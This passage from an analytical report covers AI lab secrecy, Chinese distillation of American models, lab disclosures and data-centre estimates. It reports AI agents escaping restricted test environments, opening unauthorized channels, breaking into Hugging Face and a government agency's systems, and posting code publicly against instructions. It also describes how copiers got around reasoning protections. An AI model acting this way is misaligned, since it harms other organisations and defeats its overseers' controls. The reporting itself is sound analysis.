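A rival may also be able to buy training data openly. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, published by the Russian business site RB.RU, that the founders of two data companies, Micro1 and Scale AI, have criticized Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Mercor's head denies that the company helped anyone copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Both accusers have a commercial reason to damage Mercor, so their claims need independent confirmation. If they are right, Chinese developers may be buying some of the data that the labs pay experts to produce, or something close to it.

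### Accidents, outside safety researchers and AI agents

In spring 2026, Anthropic accidentally released some of the code for Claude Code, its programming assistant. The code leaked through a map file in a package on npm, a public library of software that programmers can download. A map file helps with debugging by linking the compressed code that customers run to the readable original. *Explained* (2026), an account of the Mercor hack by the security company Halborn, briefly mentions the leak.

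Claude Code is the software around a model, so its source code doesn't include the weights. A competitor could still study how Anthropic gives a model instructions and tools for long programming tasks. Code can also contain unfinished features that hint at a company's plans. Chinese developers could read the leaked code as easily as anyone else, without any espionage.

Halborn also reports that unauthorized users used Mythos, a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release because it could find previously unknown software flaws. They could use it as a hacking tool without having its weights, though Anthropic could presumably cut off their access. Two years earlier, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, had told The New York Times that the company's latest technology would probably not do great harm to society in someone else's hands.

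Some disclosures are deliberate but have nothing to do with a rival state. OpenAI dismissed three researchers after an internal investigation found that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal alleged that they had shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organization that was helping to analyse OpenAI's models, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI fires 3 researchers over data mishandling allegations*. Neither the organization's name nor the material is public. If the allegation is correct, the case shows that rules that keep information from spies can also keep it from people checking whether a model is safe.

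Secrets can also leak through AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Labs use agents in their own programming and research. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had posted publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, against its instructions. An agent working on confidential code could expose it in the same way, without anyone recruiting an employee or breaking into the lab.

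That month OpenAI's agents also escaped from restricted test environments, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents set up unauthorized communication channels and shared information between tests that should have been separate. A review of other activity by OpenAI found that in June a model had entered a non-public system of Services Australia, a government agency, and retrieved internal files and credentials. In both cases the agents took other organizations' data, and the published accounts don't describe a loss of OpenAI's own secrets. But an agent that can get around controls on its internet access could also send information out.

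A lab can record everything an agent does on its servers, but it can't record everything an employee does outside work. The records help only if somebody examines them in time, which Google did not do with its records of Ding's uploads. OpenAI has since tightened its network restrictions and expanded its monitoring. The incidents probably gave rival states some knowledge of OpenAI's progress, because its public explanations revealed what its experimental agents could do.

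### Has China penetrated every frontier lab?

Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government on AI risks, thinks the problem goes far beyond the public cases. It claimed in a 2025 report, *America's Superintelligence Project*, that China has almost certainly penetrated all the frontier labs.

Most of the evidence in Gladstone's report comes from interviews with people at the labs, data-centre operators and national security officials, many of them unnamed. A former OpenAI researcher described two security vulnerabilities and said the company had left one of them open for months after staff reported it internally. OpenAI said the claims appeared to be outdated. Gladstone also heard of an attack on a large American technology company's AI data centre in which someone stole intellectual property, but it did not name the company.

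An open weakness shows that China could have got in, and the data-centre story suggests that somebody did get into one company. To extend that conclusion to every lab, Gladstone has to reason from China's motives and abilities. This reasoning is sensible, though not conclusive. China's intelligence services are among the most capable in the world and have strong reasons to want the labs' secrets, and Anthropic has conceded that it can't reliably keep out state hackers who use advanced methods.

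The word "all" makes the claim much harder to defend. Suppose there are five frontier labs and China has a 90% chance of having penetrated each. If the chances are independent, the probability that it has penetrated all five is 59%. To be 95% sure about all five, one would need to be 99% sure about each. The chances are probably not independent, since a service that can get into one lab can probably get into others with similar defences, so the probability for all five would be higher than 59%. But Gladstone would still need strong evidence about each lab, and it has published very little.

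Whether China has penetrated the labs also depends on what counts as penetration. On a loose definition, a single employee or contractor who occasionally tells a Chinese official something useful would be enough. The labs have thousands of staff and many suppliers, so most of them have quite likely been penetrated in this sense. A stricter definition would require lasting access to a lab's most valuable secrets, including its weights, and the published evidence doesn't come close to showing that. The Chinese distillation campaigns that US agencies allege are weak evidence against such access, because developers who had the weights would have less reason to collect a model's answers through its public interface. But a spy service might keep stolen weights from commercial companies, much as Kurchatov kept the stolen atomic papers from most of his own scientists.

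No public case shows a state stealing from a frontier lab, but this is only weak evidence against Gladstone's claims. OpenAI's executives kept an intrusion from the public and the FBI for more than a year, and might never have disclosed it. Google caught Ding, an amateur who was promoting his theft to investors. Halborn warns that other companies affected by the LiteLLM attack may not have noticed it. The victims in these cases either didn't know at first or had reasons not to talk, and a professional intelligence service would be more careful than Ding was.

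The lack of a public case is weak evidence that a lab hasn't been penetrated, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that China has penetrated a particular lab, and that one in ten penetrations becomes public within a few years. If a few years pass without a public case, their estimate should fall only to about 47%. The estimate would fall much further if most penetrations came to light quickly, but RAND's interviews suggest that few top-tier state attacks do.

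China has probably obtained useful information from inside at least one American lab, but the claim that it has penetrated all of them is a guess. People in US counterintelligence may know more than they can publish.

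## Copying models through their public interfaces

A rival can pay to use a frontier model, save the answers and train its own model on them, without breaking into the lab's network. American companies and agencies allege that Chinese developers do this on an enormous scale, which China denies. The companies have fairly strong evidence that copying takes place, but it is much less clear how much of China's progress it explains.

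### How distillation works

In distillation, the stronger model is called the teacher and the weaker one the student. Labs often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Toner gives the example of Google, which distils its Flash models from larger Gemini models.

Google researchers developed the original version of distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Their student model learned to match the teacher model's probabilities as well as its final answers. If the teacher gave a photograph a 90% chance of showing a dog, 9% a wolf and 1% a car, the student also learned that dogs look more like wolves than like cars. Someone copying a language model through an API usually sees only the words the model produces, without their probabilities, and so gets less from each answer.

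A rival developer that wants to copy another model's skill at accounting, for example, first needs access to that model. Anthropic doesn't sell its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese developer has to go through resellers that run networks of fake accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with other customers' requests. When Anthropic bans an account, the reseller opens another.

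The developer's engineers then write tens of thousands of variations on accounting problems. Software spreads these across the accounts, saves Larch-4's answers and throws out the bad ones.

The simplest way to train on the answers is supervised fine-tuning. The student is given a saved question and predicts Larch-4's answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The error on each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the student assigned to the token in Larch-4's answer. The error is 2.3 if *p* is 10% and 0.1 if *p* is 90%. Training reduces this error, which makes the student more likely to answer as Larch-4 would.

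The developer can also use reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scores well. Larch-4 can supply the tasks or grade the attempts. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to grade attempts.

### What a copier can and can't take

The student model learns to imitate the teacher model's behaviour on the kinds of question the engineers asked. If the answers include reasoning steps, the student can also learn some of the teacher's reasoning. The student's developer also gets training data that it would otherwise have to buy from a supplier like Mercor or pay specialists to write.

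The copier doesn't get the weights, so it needs its own model, which must already be fairly capable before fine-tuning on another model's answers will help much. The answers also don't show how the lab trained the original model, including which data it used, in what order, and which experiments failed.

Distilling a model reveals hardly anything about the lab's progress. The copier learns how good the released model is, as every other customer does, but learns nothing directly about the lab's unreleased models or planned training runs.

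### What the American companies reported

According to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, as Just Security reports. Toner told senators that Google had also reported distillation by Chinese firms, and that Anthropic's account was the most detailed of the three.

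Anthropic published that account on 23 February, alleging that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, mostly about programming and using software tools, and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude for censorship-safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from these subjects.

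Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in naming the three companies. It relied on internet addresses, the data attached to each request and, in some cases, other companies that had seen the same activity. It described this evidence but didn't publish the records, so outsiders can't check it. The company also has a commercial interest in the matter, and it used the same post to argue for the limits on chip exports that it has long supported.

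The numbers grew in September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic accusa Alibaba e DeepSeek* gives a total of nearly 200 million exchanges. The table compares the February figures with those in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

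| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | – | Over 3.4 million, June to July 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | – |

These figures don't give a growth rate, because they cover different periods and Anthropic may have got better at detecting copiers. Its count for Alibaba had already risen fast. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses.

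### What copying reveals about the copier

A developer that copies a model through its API also shows the model's owner what the developer is working on. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The copying therefore gave a US lab progress knowledge about Chinese competitors, including which skills they were trying to improve and roughly when.

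Chinese AI labs may also have exposed their customers' secrets. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly passed about 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. DeepSeek allegedly did much the same with requests from people who used its models through other companies' tools. Some of the exchanges contained sensitive information from multinational companies and people linked to states, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). TecnoAndroid adds that some of the requests Moonshot sent to Anthropic, an American company, seemed to come from the Chinese military.

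### The White House memo and the September advisory

On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memo saying that foreign entities, mainly in China, were "engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems" (quoted by the think tank CNAS, 2026). Michael Kratsios, who heads the office, also argued that the copied models' abilities might not last as American companies got better at detecting copiers, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). TechRadar reports that a State Department cable then told diplomats to raise the issue with foreign governments.

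The government gave far more detail on 8 September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests since at least late 2024.

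The agencies said Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most advanced models. They said MiniMax had used Claude Code for its own programming and tried to trick it into identifying as a MiniMax product. They also said that by mid-2026 Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning (Help Net Security, *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, 2026).

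The agencies don't provide the records behind their lists of copied models, and some details don't fit their claims. They say DeepSeek copied several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One of these is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1, so it can't have helped to train the original R1. The agencies may mean the updated versions of V3 that DeepSeek released later. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, but OpenAI gives away that model's weights, so nobody needs a fake account to use it.

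The claim about Fable 5 is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's September report, which mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models. Infobae reports that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills and gave up because the model's defences were too strong. If that was the one case, the agencies are describing copying by Moonshot that Anthropic either had not seen or had not reported. Moonshot says K3 improved because of changes to its architecture.

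These problems weaken the claims about particular models more than the general accusation, which three American companies had already made. But the agencies and the companies aren't fully independent sources. Anthropic's February post and the advisory both mention MiniMax's switch within 24 hours, so the agencies probably got some of their material from Anthropic.

The agencies also say that the Chinese government likely knew about the campaigns. Chinese officials could hardly have missed the public accusations, so they probably knew by early 2026 at the latest. However, SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies present no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated the campaigns.

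### China's reply and the American response

China's embassy in Washington had dismissed the April memo as "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. In September it called the American talk of distillation a "deliberate attack" on the progress of China's AI industry, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said China's AI development reflected its self-reliance and strength in science. The commerce ministry accused the United States of having "extensively distilled Chinese models", ITPro reports. Several Chinese developers publish their weights, so Americans can easily distil those models, often with permission.

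Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded to the advisory by threatening sanctions and additions to the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign companies that generally can't buy American technology without a licence. A panel of government departments had already approved adding DeepSeek and more than a hundred other Chinese firms by June 2026, but the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

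No sanction for distillation itself appears to have followed by early December. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six affiliates to the list in November, but for suspected diversion of AI chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. A rule that took effect on 19 November also restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad.

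### Do Chinese developers depend on distillation?

The three agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns as evidence. But Toner testified in April that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up. She considered several other factors at least as important, including the skill of Chinese engineers and other ways of acquiring American know-how.

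Toner spoke before Anthropic raised its count from 16 million exchanges to nearly 200 million, and the higher count makes the agencies' view somewhat more plausible. But when copying is cheap, its scale is a poor guide to its importance. Exame cites a price of $50 per million output tokens for Fable. At that price, Alibaba's 151 million answers would have cost about $7.5 million if they averaged a thousand tokens each, or about $75 million if they averaged ten thousand. Resellers charge much less than the official price, and a company as large as Alibaba might well spend that much on something useful but not essential.

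The value of copying also depends on the stage of training. Pretraining, the long first stage on trillions of words, takes most of the computing power, while post-training uses much smaller sets of examples and tasks. A few billion copied tokens would add little to pretraining but could make up a large part of post-training. Distillation could therefore be central to how a company improves an existing model but contribute much less to building a new one.

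A developer could measure the effect by post-training two copies of the same model, one with answers from American models in its data and one without, and testing both. The Chinese companies could do this easily and may have done so privately. Outside researchers could try something similar with a Chinese model whose weights are public, but they would have to guess what data the company had used. Toner wants the FBI and the intelligence agencies to look for emails and memos that discuss distillation, which might show how much of a company's training data comes from American models.

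There is now some early evidence of what happens when copiers lose access. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story published in The Business Times in November 2026, relies on unnamed people familiar with the companies. One said that better safeguards against distillation had helped to delay Z.AI's next flagship, GLM-5.5. Another said that the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, and that it had begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead.

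If the sources are right, distillation made a real contribution, but the evidence doesn't show that it was the main one. Z.AI still released a smaller upgrade, GLM-5.4, that month. The November chip rule also makes it hard to attribute any later delay to safeguards alone. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for losing distillation.

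Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that blocking distillation would soon hurt some labs' post-training for intermediate releases, while limits on computing power would do more damage to the large pretraining runs behind flagship models (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). On present evidence, Chan's account is more convincing than the agencies' claim about a "critical core", but the agencies may have evidence they can't publish.

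### Why labs hide a model's reasoning

The intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes out before it answers are especially useful for copying it. A model trained on the full working of a tax problem, rather than just the final figure, can learn how to solve similar problems. Anthropic normally shows customers only summaries of this reasoning, according to TecnoAndroid, and OpenAI also protects its models' reasoning.

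Copiers have looked for ways around the protections for models' reasoning. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This produces a plausible explanation that may differ from what the model did, but it can still serve as training data. Other copiers disguised their requests for the reasoning as translation work. Infobae reported in October 2026 that a weakness had let Moonshot get past protections for Claude's reasoning. According to VOA, OpenAI says it disrupted a similar effort against its own models and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot.

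This secrecy also has drawbacks for honest customers. A programmer who gets a wrong answer may find that the summary leaves out the step where the model made its mistake. Customers also generally pay for the hidden tokens, even though they can't read them. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for outside researchers to study how a model reaches its decisions. These drawbacks are probably small for someone drafting an email and larger for a company that has to explain why it relied on a model's advice.

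### Can labs close the channel?

A lab can make copying slower and more expensive by checking customers' identities, watching for accounts that run around the clock and sharing what it finds with other labs. The agencies also recommend that labs quietly give suspected copiers altered answers, with less reasoning or an inconsistent style, or send their requests to a weaker model.

All of this depends on telling copiers from honest customers. Suppose a lab has a million business accounts and 3,500 belong to copiers, the number that Anthropic tied to Alibaba. A detector that catches 90% of the copiers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag about 3,150 copiers and nearly 10,000 honest customers. The lab could make fewer mistakes by checking only its heaviest users, but some of those are its best customers. SecureWorld notes that such customers may now wonder whether they are getting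 worse answers without knowing it. Copying is probably even harder to spot when a developer forwards requests from its own customers, because real people wrote them for ordinary reasons.

Copiers can also switch to other models. When Zhipu gave up on Fable, it moved to Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. Moonshot's reported switch to Google and Meta suggests that one company's defences can send copiers to its competitors. Labs could share more information about suspicious accounts, but Toner says their lawyers advise them to limit this for fear of breaking competition law. She wants the Justice Department to make clear that they may cooperate.

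Even good defences cannot rule out distillation, because answers that are useful to customers are also useful for training a student model. The only sure way to stop it is to keep a model from outside customers altogether. A lab might do that for a few months, or with a model it considers dangerous, but it needs sales to pay for its next training run. Chinese developers will therefore probably keep copying some of what each new American model can do, though only after its release and at greater expense than before.

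## What labs and their data centres reveal openly

A rival that copies a lab's released models learns hardly anything about the ones still in development, but labs themselves publish some information about those models. Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI research, and that outsiders need evidence from inside the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both published such evidence in September.

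An analyst at a foreign intelligence agency can read what AI labs publish as easily as anyone else. The analyst would probably look first for signs of intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors, because some strategists want states to threaten to sabotage a rival that attempts it.

### Anthropic's automation index

On 17 September Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that Anthropic took the figure from internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement.

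"Leads" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5. At AL5, the AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution on its own.

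Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings. Outsiders can't repeat the exercise because they don't have the records.

The share of work that Claude leads rose from 1% to 26% in six months, but projections from that rise depend heavily on the curve assumed. If the share kept growing by 25 percentage points every six months, Claude would lead all of the work by early 2028. If it followed an S-shaped curve, as the spread of new technologies often does, Claude would lead more than 90% by February 2027. Neither projection gives a date for recursion, because both concern work that people still supervise, and the last tasks to automate may be the hardest.

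The index doesn't measure research speed either. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real gain could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, since people have to check what it produces.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company supported its claim with several measurements but gave no single test that the system had to pass.

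By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every human workday. That is about 25 hours, roughly what a single agent per researcher would add by running around the clock. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at tasks with a known outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a researcher had to step in at least once. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents produced. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI noted that its computing power had also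 grown.

If both companies' accounts are honest, an analyst could be fairly confident that neither had reached intelligence recursion by August. The analyst could also see where people were still needed and learn that OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. The reports give no comparable date for removing that supervision, and they don't explain the methods that made the agents better.

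### Working out the speed from outside

Some outsiders have tried to convert the labs' figures into research speed. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, applied standard economic models to this figure. They all suggest that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree, and only Claude has checked his mathematics.

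Doubling each researcher's output doesn't double a lab's progress, because experiments also need chips and time. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed. If the observed gain was fourfold, the required gain would be roughly fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the required gain at about fivefold. So a foreign analyst who knew exactly how productive Anthropic's staff were could still badly misjudge the lab's progress.

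Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to training data, results from unreleased models and staff interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty, and were confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused it.

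Rivals also learned that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August or September and one in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. These models mattered for estimating the pace of progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace.

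METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about risk. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help its competitors. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show others how to go faster.

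Redactions had mattered much less earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it identified. That study examined whether agents might act against their developers' wishes, so the change may reflect the subject more than a general turn towards secrecy. Still, labs seem to become much more guarded when the evidence explains why their research is speeding up.

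### System cards and incident reports

A lab usually publishes a system card with a new model, describing its abilities, test results and known risks. An analyst can compare successive cards from the same lab to see how quickly its models are getting better at hacking or programming. Anthropic's cards now also include estimates of the company's own acceleration. The card for Haiku 5.5, a model from autumn 2026, put it at 1.7 times. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

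Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which can mention models that customers can't use. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report disclosed two such models, one about as capable as Mythos 5 and another "somewhat more capable". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with the private version that METR read. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private version it put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. A foreign reader of the public version would have had a roughly correct picture, but wouldn't have known how close Anthropic thought it was to doubling its research speed.

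The reports may not cover a lab's strongest model or give enough evidence for their conclusions. The claims in Anthropic's February report covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, not the more capable Mythos Preview. METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected that a staff survey had a small sample and that the section neglected the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

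Incident reports can reveal things a lab had not planned to announce. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* recounts that when OpenAI explained its agents' attack on Hugging Face, rivals learned that one of the models involved was unreleased and more powerful than OpenAI's recent GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, so OpenAI had less choice about the timing than it has with a system card.

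System cards usually leave out how the lab built the model. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture, training data and computing power, citing competition and safety. In November 2026, however, the company published a measurement that labs had generally kept private. *Perplexity and Intelligence* tracks how well OpenAI's models predict the next token in the company's internal code, before further training adds skills such as long reasoning.

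The measure is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the right token. A student model reduces the same error in distillation. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37%. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 (40%), and a recent model that began solving open problems in mathematics scored about 0.76 (47%). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

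A rival can follow OpenAI's progress on this scale but can't easily place its own models on it, because it doesn't have OpenAI's code. The scores also miss much of what makes a model useful. As thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the improvement between them came from later stages of training and from reasoning.

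### From megawatts to chips

A large data centre is hard to hide. Satellite photographs show the buildings and their cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so an analyst can count the cooling units, estimate how much heat they can remove, and from that work out roughly how much power the chips can draw. Construction permits and applications to run gas turbines often state how much power the owner expects to need.

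Thermal images can show which equipment at a data centre is running. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center photographed Elon Musk's first AI data centre in Memphis with a thermal camera. The images showed 33 gas turbines giving off heat, although the city's mayor had said that only 15 were in use.

In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, a newer data centre of Musk's company SpaceXAI, as the largest in operation, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts (MW). The table converts that capacity into computing power, on the assumptions that 946 MW is the power for the whole site and that all its chips are Nvidia GB200s. The other assumptions are round numbers that don't come from Epoch.

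| Quantity | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power for the whole site | Epoch's estimate | 946 MW |
| Power for the computers | 80% of the total, with the rest for cooling and losses | 757 MW |
| Number of AI chips | 2 kilowatts each, including a share of the supporting equipment | About 380,000 |
| Combined peak speed | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip | About 9.5 × 10²⁰ operations per second |
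| One training run | All the chips for 100 days, at 35% of peak speed | About 3 × 10²⁷ operations |

If the computers get between 70% and 90% of the power and each chip needs 1.8 to 2.2 kilowatts, the site has between 300,000 and 470,000 chips. The same power could run about 540,000 of Nvidia's older H100s, which need roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, but their combined speed would be only a little over half as great. Analysts also look for purchase announcements and photographs from inside the buildings to work out which chips a site uses.

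This estimate is an upper limit on what the site can do. The owner could use every chip for one large training run, but could also split them among thousands of small experiments, use them to answer customers' questions or rent them to another company.

OpenAI's own figures show a large change inside its data centres that a satellite analyst would probably have missed. On 7 August, it restricted work on Astra, then an unreleased model, because of evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, OpenAI cut the chips assigned to Astra-class models in one category of training by 59.2%. It gave other models 17.2% more, which made up for about 85% of the cut, so the total hardly changed.

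Detailed electricity data could show a bit more. Power draw swings during a large training run because thousands of chips work and pause together, while customer traffic tends to rise and fall with the time of day. A spy at the electricity company might therefore be able to tell training a model from serving customers, but not what the model was for or whether it was any good.

### Pressure for more disclosure and for less

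Toner argues that AI companies can be more open because most of the information of public interest isn't a trade secret. She wants them to share test results and data on automated research, and to explain what goals they train their models to pursue and why they consider their safety precautions sufficient. Architectures, training recipes and full datasets would stay private. She suggests that companies publish what they safely can, give national security test results directly to the government, and let independent auditors inspect other sensitive material on company premises. She adds that spies could already steal commercially sensitive information from the companies, so the extra risk of sharing it depends on where the recipients would store it.

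Anthropic's redactions complicate this argument because they concern automated research, which is on Toner's list of things to disclose. Anthropic could safely publish the conclusion that it was moving about twice as fast, but apparently not the technical reasons for it. Toner's auditors could see those reasons, which would solve part of the problem, but the public would still have to trust the auditors.

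Governments are pushing for more disclosure. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish their safety plans, from which they may redact trade secrets, and to report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect in January 2027. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand technical documents from developers, test their models and fine companies that don't comply. Its officials must keep trade secrets confidential, so foreign analysts learn little directly from these powers, but the files the Commission collects are another target for theft.

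Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic has also promised to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to its employees'. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has pledged to do the same. These evaluators should be able to catch misleading claims that readers of a public report would miss. But they would also know a great deal about the labs' progress, so foreign spies could try to recruit them.

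Some companies resist disclosure. SpaceXAI is challenging some of California's AI transparency rules in court. A lab that publishes its evidence also invites criticism like METR's review of Anthropic's February report, and reports about escaped agents are embarrassing. Anthropic's stock market listing probably encourages some disclosures and discourages others. The company must tell investors about serious risks, and the public learned from such a disclosure that job applicants had used false identities. But shareholders may sue over an optimistic forecast that proves wrong, so the company's lawyers have reason to prefer vague forecasts.

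Toner argues that even Congress and the executive branch can see little of how private companies build frontier AI. In the past, she says, the government and closely associated firms developed technologies of this strategic importance. A few small voluntary programmes let the companies share information with the National Security Agency and with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that works with AI developers. Toner notes that the government could use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives it powers over industry, to require more information through secure channels. Until it does, most members of Congress will have to rely largely on the same public reports that foreign analysts read, and a state with a well-placed spy in a lab could know more than they do about the lab's progress.

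## DeepSeek-R1 and the view into Chinese labs

The United States also needs to know how far Chinese labs have got, but it was late to learn of DeepSeek's progress. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek, a company that grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released a reasoning model called R1. DeepSeek claimed that R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on several tests, and anyone could download its weights for free. A week later, US technology shares fell sharply. Nvidia alone lost $589 billion in market value, according to Mok, in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. The new administration seemed as surprised as investors, wrote Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*. Yet DeepSeek had been publishing its work for more than a year.

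### What DeepSeek had published before R1

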